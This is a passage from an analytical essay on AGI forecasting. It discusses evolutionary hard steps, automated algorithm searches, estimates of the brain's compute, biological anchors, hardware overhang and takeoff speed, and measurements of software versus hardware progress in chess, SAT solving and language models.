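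The conjecture rests on analogies with difficult problems in computer science. One reader objected that a problem can become exponentially harder as it grows and still be manageable at the size that matters, and the post's author agreed. Another reader argued that chimpanzees already have self-awareness and some understanding of other minds, which would put the hard step earlier. The proposal is still useful because it shows that one very lucky event could undermine the recency argument even if the five premises hold.

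Our ancestors, with a breeding population of about 8,000, would have had about two billion births in the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. If each birth were an independent try, and no part of the combination helped on its own, they could be expected to hit a combination of about 31 bits in that time. The same population could be expected to hit one of about 38 bits in a billion years, so a combination of 40 bits would count as a hard step.

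A computer might find a short design fairly easily. There are about 10¹² combinations of 40 bits, so if testing each one took 10¹² FLOP, the whole search would take 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. At 100 bits, the search would take about 10⁴² FLOP, more than the corrected low estimate for repeating all of evolution. So a step that was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, but only if it was no more than moderately improbable. We can't tell from the timing of evolution whether a step required 40 bits or 100.

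Engineers may also be able to avoid the search. The most popular candidate for a recent hard step is language. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that only two steps in the history of life, the genetic code and symbolic language, were hard in a special way. In both, a code and its interpreter were each useless without the other, so they had to arise together. They compare this to a hunt in which catching a stag requires everybody's cooperation, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Someone who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, so a group can keep hunting hares indefinitely.

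Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and it may exaggerate the gap. A few words are useful even without grammar, and wild bonobos combine calls in simple ways, so our ancestors may have benefited from partial success.

Even if they are right, the builders of language models faced a different problem, because the code already existed in trillions of words of text and only the interpreter was missing. Training rewards a model for every slight improvement in predicting the next word, which is like having the meter that counts correct switches. This let a computer take gradually a step that evolution could take only by luck. That is probably the best reason to doubt that a hard step between apes and humans still stands in the way of AGI. It fails if the lucky step produced something that text doesn't convey, such as the ability to keep learning that Byrnes thinks language models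 lack.

### Letting machines do the searching

Researchers have also tried to automate the search for learning methods, on a far smaller scale than evolution. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary algorithm that started with empty programs and built them up from 65 basic mathematical operations. It changed programs at random and kept those that were best at learning to classify small images. It found a simple neural network that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network to reduce its errors. It then found refinements that people had already invented, such as adding noise to the inputs.

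Even for simple tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹², which is about the chance of setting a group of 40 on-off switches correctly at random. Evolution did better than random sampling, and its advantage was greater on harder tasks, so partial success clearly earned some reward. A large run used about 10,000 processor cores for five days, or around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at ten billion operations per core per second.

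Later searches gave the computer a better starting point. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues started a search from a standard human-designed rule for adjusting a network's weights, and it led to Lion, a simpler rule that needs less memory. Lion trained some image models with as little as a fifth of the computing, though on language models it was as good as the standard rule or somewhat better. The search took about 3,000 chip-days on an older type of Google AI chip, or at most about 10²² FLOP. People then had to remove the useless parts of the winning program before they could see its principle.

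The most impressive result came from Google DeepMind in 2025. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had many AI agents play 57 Atari video games, while a separate network determined how each agent learned from its rewards. The system gradually adjusted that network so that the agents learned better. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and worked well on games not used in the search. The search used 1,024 chip cores for 64 hours, at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. The rule is a neural network, so the researchers found a better learning method but not a short statement of how it works.

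Other searches use a language model to propose the changes. In a 2025 project called ASI-Arch, Yixiu Liu and colleagues let AI agents design, program and test variations on one component of language models. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time and produced 106 designs that the team considered improvements. A language model is trained on text about earlier attempts, so it wastes fewer tests than random mutation does. But the networks tested were small, and a design that performs better at that size may lose its advantage in a large model.

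All these searches were feasible because each test took little compute. Researchers can tell within minutes or hours whether a small network can classify images, but a new principle of general intelligence might show its value only after a long training run. If each test took 10²¹ FLOP, a compute budget of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a million tests, enough to search a single group of 20 switches.

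## Whether existing computers are already powerful enough

McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for intelligence, and Byrnes thinks a gaming PC from 2023 probably is. No existing program proves either of them right. The brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so people who want to test such claims usually start by estimating how much computing it does per second. Multiplying that estimate by the length of a person's upbringing also gives a figure for the computing used in training, which we can compare with what AI companies now use.

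### Counting the brain's signals

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts about these numbers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the steps. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. A very simple model of what a spike does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real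 effect is more complicated, which gives

lowest: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

highest: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also budgets between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range probably covers learning too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other signalling, such as slow chemical signals and signals from cells that are not neurons, to add little because it is slower, less precise or less common.

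He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would suffice, so the minimum could be lower.

The number could be far too low or far too high. One neural network that closely imitates a single neuron needs so much computation that a whole brain of them might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Much less might be enough, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but he warns that experts who favour them may have been overrepresented in his interviews.

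### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided counting synapses. He took a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to program, the retina, and scaled up. By Moravec's 1998 figures, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points in the image, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

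The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which was about a thirtieth as powerful. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth.

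In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain changed. In the 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10¹² operations a second. Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons gave 10¹³, and scaling up by volume gave 10¹⁴, because neurons in the rest of the brain tend to be larger. Even the first estimate looked horribly pessimistic to his colleagues, whose computers managed a million operations a second. His adviser, McCarthy, joked that the missing theoretical breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

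Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling those numbers up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. But these networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

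The same method gives a far lower answer when applied to object recognition. A network that classifies images takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that a person can recognise. The visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. Still, the two uses of this method differ by up to nine powers of ten, so it seems much less precise than counting synapses.

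Moravec's forecast of hardware prices has held up very well. He predicted that a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 and performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But Moravec also estimated that the brain holds 100 terabytes, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less. Whether a gaming PC is powerful enough therefore depends a great deal on how much a brain stores.

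### The case for a gaming PC

Byrnes's 75% estimate applies three years after researchers widely know how to build an AGI that does science as well as von Neumann, which gives them time to make it efficient. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he also gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or better.

For computing speed he takes the low end of Carlsmith's figures, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second at 1 FLOP each. He thinks even this is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because it estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons, and engineers need only reproduce what the neurons accomplish. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, an exact imitation of a 1990 Super Nintendo games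 console struggled to run at full speed on a PC with a thousand times the console's clock speed, while rougher imitations had run the same games well on PCs of the 1990s.

But only someone who knows what the neurons accomplish can use the shortcut. If the claim that existing computers are powerful enough depends on that shortcut, then lacking the right theory both delays the program and increases the hardware it needs.

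On memory, Byrnes starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He guesses that it could fit into 100 gigabytes and would still hold 100 times as much of its kind of knowledge (vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects) as any person does. A person's share would then be one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes. As a check, he considers how fast someone would have to memorise things:

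100 bits per second × 25 years ≈ 8 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 10 gigabytes

That already seems rather fast to him. It would mean the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit it stores. His explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact that enters into a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes thinks those books would take up about three gigabytes as compressed text, and possibly much more. He kept his odds the same, although 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second, compared with 100 times for ten gigabytes. Byrnes replies that people leave most of their memories dormant at any moment, which is why they sometimes need a reminder to connect a painting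 with an old drawing.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, thinks the estimate is too low. A graphics card reaches its full speed only on dense grids of numbers, while each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others. Filling the gaps with zeros raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fetching each connection from memory as needed would instead require about 100 cards. He adds that compressing the connections would not help, because compressed data takes more computing to use.

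Byrnes answers by comparing the brain with GPT-3. Running GPT-3 once and adjusting it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. In the 0.3 seconds that a thought might last, the tenth of the cortex that does similar work would use ten times as much. On this comparison, which favors GPT-3 by treating one of its steps as equal to a human thought, the brain isn't saving computation by using so many synapses. Even if Cannell is right, 100 such cards cost about $160,000, which many small companies could afford. His objection casts doubt on whether a single PC is enough, but it only slightly weakens the claim that existing computers are powerful enough.

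### A chip from 1982

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He thinks a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human researchers managed it on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes could find no written justification for either claim.

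One objection is that a 286 is too slow to keep up with a video camera. A modest picture has about 300,000 points, so three operations on each point, ten times a second, come to nine million operations a second, several times what the chip could do. A 286 therefore can't see as people do, but this may not matter for reasoning, since blind people are no less intelligent. The objection about memory is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, about 600 times less than Byrnes's lower estimate of what a person knows. A program can sometimes work out a fact again when it needs it, but a slow chip leaves little time for that, and some facts, such as street names, can't be worked out by reasoning.

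A remark by Christiano makes the general direction of Yudkowsky's claim easier to accept. A program can beat any human at chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain, so how hard people find a task doesn't show how much computing it needs. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no bigger than a crow's, if designed for science, would outdo human scientists, whose brains evolution barely selected for such work. However, nobody has yet built such a mind, and the systems that produce new mathematics are large.

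Byrnes's greatest doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with scale. The first AGI would then need far more than a gaming PC, even though a program that could run on one was possible all along. In January 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI that passes its easier test of human parity, over three thousand times Byrnes's figure. He suspects that forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms would be found.

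### Thirty years of brain time

The same estimates can be extended from running to training. A person takes about 30 years to become, say, a trained scientist, and 30 years is close to 10⁹ seconds. With Carlsmith's central estimate,

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI puts the largest training run with a known figure, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times as much, though the ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

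| Brain, FLOP/s | Over 30 years, FLOP | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Newer models may have used more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum estimate, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and projects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. A reply points out that the strongest, Fable and Mythos, could be exceptions.

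The argument that software is the limit now seems simple. A person reaches adult intelligence with about 10²⁴ FLOP. AI companies have used hundreds of times that and still have no machine that matches people in virtually all cognitive tasks, so they must be using a worse method. Comparing AI models also suggests that they don't lack raw compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

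If someone discovered the brain's method, hardware would hardly delay its use. The largest data centre in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up, the data centre could do the computation of about 400 human upbringings a month.

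#### Evolution did some of the training

A baby's brain starts with a design that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, not with random connections. Evolution tested that design in animals whose nervous systems performed something like 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. An estimate that counts only the first 30 years of a person's life leaves out nearly all of that computation.

This is true, but everything evolution passed on has to fit into the genome's 775 megabytes. In an AI system, an inherited design and learning method would count as software, and even a stock of inborn skills would be tiny beside a language model's hundreds of gigabytes. People who make this reply therefore accept that AI lacks good software, but dispute how little compute it would take to find it. Their argument supports the view that the search for a method will use enormous amounts of compute, but not the view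 that AI needs larger training runs with the present method.

#### The brain may compute more than the estimate

A 30-year upbringing would use more compute than Grok 4's training only if the brain ran at more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is above the range Carlsmith finds most plausible but well below the level he thinks unlikely, so nobody can rule it out. Cannell's figure for running the brain's sparse connections on graphics cards is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that rate, Grok 4's training compute would equal five upbringings instead of 500, and the Claude models that used 10²⁶ FLOP or less would have had at most about one each.

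A lower surplus considerably weakens the argument from total compute. It doesn't show that hardware is insufficient, because every leading company could still match the compute of one human upbringing.

#### The shortfall may be in experience

Current models learn mainly from text, while a child sees, touches and tries things out. If this difference explains why models fall short of human intelligence, an AI with the right experience would need no new method. The amount of sensory data can't be the explanation, since people who are blind from birth receive much less of it and reason just as well. A more plausible explanation is that children act on the world and observe the results, while text contains only other people's reports of doing that.

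The comparison of lifetimes also leaves out a difference in what the two kinds of training produce. Thirty years of learning produce one person who knows one or two fields well. A leading model has a working knowledge of nearly every field and dozens of languages, so some of its hundreds of lifetimes of training went into breadth. Sutskever defines AGI as an excellent learner with little learned content. By that definition, the breadth was unnecessary, and the extra training is strong evidence of a poor learning method. The extra training is less surprising if the goal is a machine that can do every job immediately.

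Children also learn much more from each word than language models do, possibly because they use more compute. By the age of 13, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has performed about 4 × 10²³ FLOP and heard fewer than 100 million words, which is at least 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. Llama 3.1 used about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per token in training. Even if only a tenth of the brain works on language, it uses over a hundred times as much compute per word as Llama used per token. Carl Shulman has suggested a similar explanation. Under the scaling rules for language models, a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years, far longer than early humans lived. Evolution may therefore have produced a brain much larger than those rules would recommend for a human lifetime, because a larger network learns more from each example.

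If Shulman is right, children owe some of their efficiency to hardware. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because people's skills stop improving long before they have had millions of years of practice, and he expects the cortex to follow different rules. Developers can't get the same benefit just by training longer on the same text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that language models learn almost as much from up to four passes over a text as from fresh text, but eventually gain almost nothing from further passes. To use as much computing per word as a child does, developers would need bigger networks, a better method or both.

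The surplus is good evidence that present methods learn less efficiently than the brain. Inefficient methods can still work, though, so it is weak evidence about whether present methods would reach AGI with more compute.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used numbers like these to forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities as "anchors" for the amount of training compute it might need. The smallest was the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, before adjustments, and the largest was the total for evolution. For most of the others, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train one of that size. She gave each anchor a weight, with only about 5% on the lifetime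 anchor, and projected cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this kind of forecast never works. He argued that brains, evolution and machine learning use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount another needs. He compared the method to expecting AGI once computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain uses 20 watts. He thought AGI would probably arrive before Cotra's median, through methods her model left out. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as rough limits. He argued that they could be used to show that AGI was unlikely to need more compute than people could afford this century, even if they couldn't identify the year.

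Taken literally, the lifetime anchor has failed, because Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute in 2022 and was not close to AGI. It is too early to judge Cotra's median date, but she moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Models have since produced major mathematical proofs with far less compute than most of her anchors called for, which suggests that the anchors were too high or that algorithms improved faster than she assumed. This strengthens Yudkowsky's objection that her dates were too late. His expectation that the methods would change has been less accurate so far, since the models behind these results descend from the language models of 2020.

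### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg asked in 2010 what would happen after the first human-level AI, depending on what had delayed it. They assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to the hardware running it, whether developers use the extra hardware to make it faster, make it larger or run more copies. At the start,

number of copies = compute available / compute needed for one AGI

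If hardware is the limit, developers will build AGI as soon as their largest computer can run it, so at first they can run only about one copy. If computing power then doubles every 18 months, they can run two copies after 18 months and a thousand after 15 years, which gives people time to notice and respond.

If hardware became sufficient at the same date but the software took another 15 years, computers would have improved a thousandfold in the meantime, and the same project could run a thousand copies of it on the first day. Sandberg concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* that it seems hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth.

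He considered the late, sharp case dangerous. Disappointing progress would leave most societies unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever came first would have an incentive to neglect safety. One remedy would be to slow hardware improvement, though he doubted anyone would want to. Another would be to speed up brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as a program. Emulation might arrive while hardware was still scarce, but it would face the same overhang if the neuroscience took too long.

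World AI computing capacity has passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If that is enough for one human mind, and if memory is no obstacle, this capacity could run 15 million minds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind it could run 150 million, and at 10¹⁷ only 150,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A developer with that share who found the missing program might therefore start with over a million copies, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind.

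A delay also adds more hardware than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Five more years at that pace would multiply quarterly sales of computing power nearly a hundredfold.

If Byrnes is right about gaming PCs, the hardware overhang has existed for years. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner is safer because there will be less spare hardware when it arrives. Byrnes replies that it is already too late to avoid the overhang this way.

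### How much one insight would have to do

Shulman and Sandberg's early case assumes that a project able to build an AGI can barely run it. Training has changed that. Byrnes estimates that bringing up a human engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as the engineer then uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Karnofsky that the same ratio could be several hundred million. A company that trained an AGI in three months could then use the same chips to run

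20 / 0.25 = 80 copies

if AGI resembles a brain, or over a billion if the ratio is 300 million. So even a hardware-limited AGI could arrive with an enormous number of copies, as long as it was expensive to train and cheap to run.

The late case has a different weakness. It assumes that the software stays useless until someone supplies a last piece, and that this piece does all the remaining work at once. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* calls it the "secret sauce", discovered in a world where processing power is already cheap and plentiful. If software instead improves in many small steps, and software and compute multiply, developers will build AGI as soon as the product of the two is large enough. Just before the final improvement, the largest project still fell short. The overhang can therefore be no bigger than that one improvement:

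spare compute at the start ≤ gain in efficiency from the last step

If the final software step to AGI triples efficiency, the available compute can be at most three times what AGI needs, even if AGI arrives in 2100. A late and smooth change is therefore coherent, as long as software improves slowly and in small steps.

The Transformer's advantage of up to 26 times over an older design gives some idea of how much one new design can gain. The compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, so a 26-fold gain equals about two years of growth. That would be a noticeable jump, but far smaller than the thousandfold overhang in the example above.

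A much larger jump is possible if the old method could not reach AGI with any amount of compute, as the methods claim implies. The gain in efficiency over the old method then has no limit, and the size of the overhang depends on how efficiently the first working version of the new method runs. Byrnes thinks a startup or university group might well find such a method, because most experiments run on small computers, and bring it to human level with whatever hardware it had. The largest data centres would then be thousands of times more powerful than the group's first machine. But a new method could start out inefficient and need years of tuning, which would let other people anticipate it and use up much of the overhang before it reached human level.

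Growth after an early AGI may not be limited to the pace of hardware progress either. Shulman and Sandberg tied that growth to new computers, but AGIs could also improve their own software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, once AI can do AI research by itself, software efficiency can still improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. Nobody has measured that range. At the lower end, computers that could barely run one AGI when it was first built could eventually run a million.

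## How much past progress came from software, hardware and data

How large an overhang could become depends on how much better software can get, and the best guide to that is how much it has already improved. Past software progress is hard to measure because computers, programs and training data all improved over the same decades. Where old programs still run, researchers can separate the effects of software and hardware by running the old program on a new machine and the new program on an old machine.

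### Beating Kasparov on a 1994 PC

Chess suits this kind of test because programs can play each other thousands of times, and the Elo scale turns the results into a single rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum user hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, to imitate older machines. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a home computer with the 100 MHz version of the 486 chip, which Intel introduced in 1994.

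This is some of the best evidence for McCarthy's view that old computers were fast enough and people just didn't know how to program them, but it doesn't extend back to the 1970s. The gap was at most a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, and it was smaller on the slower PCs of the 1980s, where no program could do very much. Chess programmers also use fast computers to improve their programs, for example by playing very many test games, so programmers in 1994 may have lacked the computing power to develop a program that their computers could have run.

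Paul Christiano also wanted to see the opposite test, and in 2021 he offered up to $10,000 for it in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He suspected that some software progress consists of adapting programs to faster machines, and would have helped little on older ones. To measure this, he proposed comparing how much compute an old and a new program need to reach each of two levels of play. Suppose the new program can match the old one with 1% of the old program's usual compute, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new one's compute to match it at its best. The software has then become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level, and adaptation to faster machines accounts for the extra factor of 100.

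A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, and the newer version needed roughly a thirtieth of the compute to match the older one, though the second figure is based on only ten games. Because these factors are so close, adaptation of the software to newer hardware seems to have mattered little over those eight years. Good home computers had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which by itself closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on how the gap is measured.

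Over a longer period the result looks different. On a modern server, hippke played 1,911 games between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s. Rebel drew 18 and won none. Combining these games with the earlier test gives a rough rating for all four pairings:

| | Mid-1990s PC | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | About 2,850 | 3,630 |

Better hardware raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, out of a total difference of 1,215, so hippke credits hardware with 23% of the progress and software with 77%. According to hippke, each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the one before, so software's share grows over longer periods.

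The bottom row of the table suggests that hardware's share of the gain also depends on the program. Better hardware raised Stockfish's rating by about 780 points, or 64% of the total gain. The estimate of 2,850 is for Stockfish 8 on a 486, which is a somewhat older program on a slower chip than the ones in the table, and the ratings come from different lists. But hardware's share would fall to 23% only if Stockfish rated above 3,350 on the old PC, which is close to Stockfish 8's rating on a modern machine.

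### Twenty years of logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured all four combinations directly. A SAT solver takes a long logical formula and looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a PC from 1999 and a computer from 2019. Each had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best solver of each generation solved this many:

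| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

The new software on the old machine did slightly better than the old software on the new machine, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The more important result is how much better the two did together:

122 more problems = 20 from hardware alone + 33 from software alone + 69 only from both

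More than half of the improvement therefore needed both better software and faster hardware. Faster hardware helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the one two decades newer. MapleSat19, from 2019, went from 77 to 195.

The choice of problems probably favours the new solvers, because the set comes mostly from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and developers have often used it to tune their solvers. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems might give different results. But their broad conclusion agrees with a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who looked at six areas, including SAT solving, chess and Go, and factoring large numbers. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

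### Why estimates for language models differ so much

Running the same test on the largest language models would be extremely expensive, because each combination would have to be trained from scratch. Researchers instead mostly compare models that companies have already released, and estimate how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. For every model they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, since companies often keep the actual figure secret.

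The simplest method is to find models that reached the same level of capability with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With only a few models, the line can be implausibly steep. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

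Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best software, the method can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Problems like these explain most of the spread in published estimates, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Nearly all the estimates also leave out much of the progress in the later stages of training, which produce the step-by-step reasoning of recent models.

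A more careful attempt is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Old models score zero on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones, so no single test can track progress for long. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that overlap with both. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

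To separate software from compute, they then assume that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the software, including the data. Meta has released several families of Llama models in which the sizes differ but the training method and data are the same, so differences within a family should come from compute. The average value of *k* across three families was 0.168. At that value, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by compute alone would take about 500 times as much of it. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

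yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A modest error in *k* changes the answer a great deal because *k* is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Estimating *k* from all the models instead of from families gives 2.7. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that software gains are the same at every scale of compute, because they had too little data to check.

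*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that are closer together, at roughly a factor of 3 or 4 a year, although one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2026 Ho's tentative best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes the later stages of training.

He sees a problem with such high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain.

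### The Transformer and the network it replaced

An earlier study estimated that language-model software became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find which improvements produced that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers and swapped one component at a time for its older version. A newer way of representing word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer function inside the network made it 1.17 times as efficient. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. Everything they tested added up to less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of 10. That leaves at least 99.5% of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

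They then compared whole designs at different scales. The older design in the comparison mentioned earlier was the LSTM, the leading one before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. They measured the Transformer's sixfold advantage over it at 10¹⁵ FLOP and the 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revised version of the analysis raises the lower figure from 6.3 to 7.9.)

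The reason is that the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. No model can predict text perfectly, but the error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks as training compute, *C*, increases:

LSTM: excess error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: excess error ∝ C^(−0.093)

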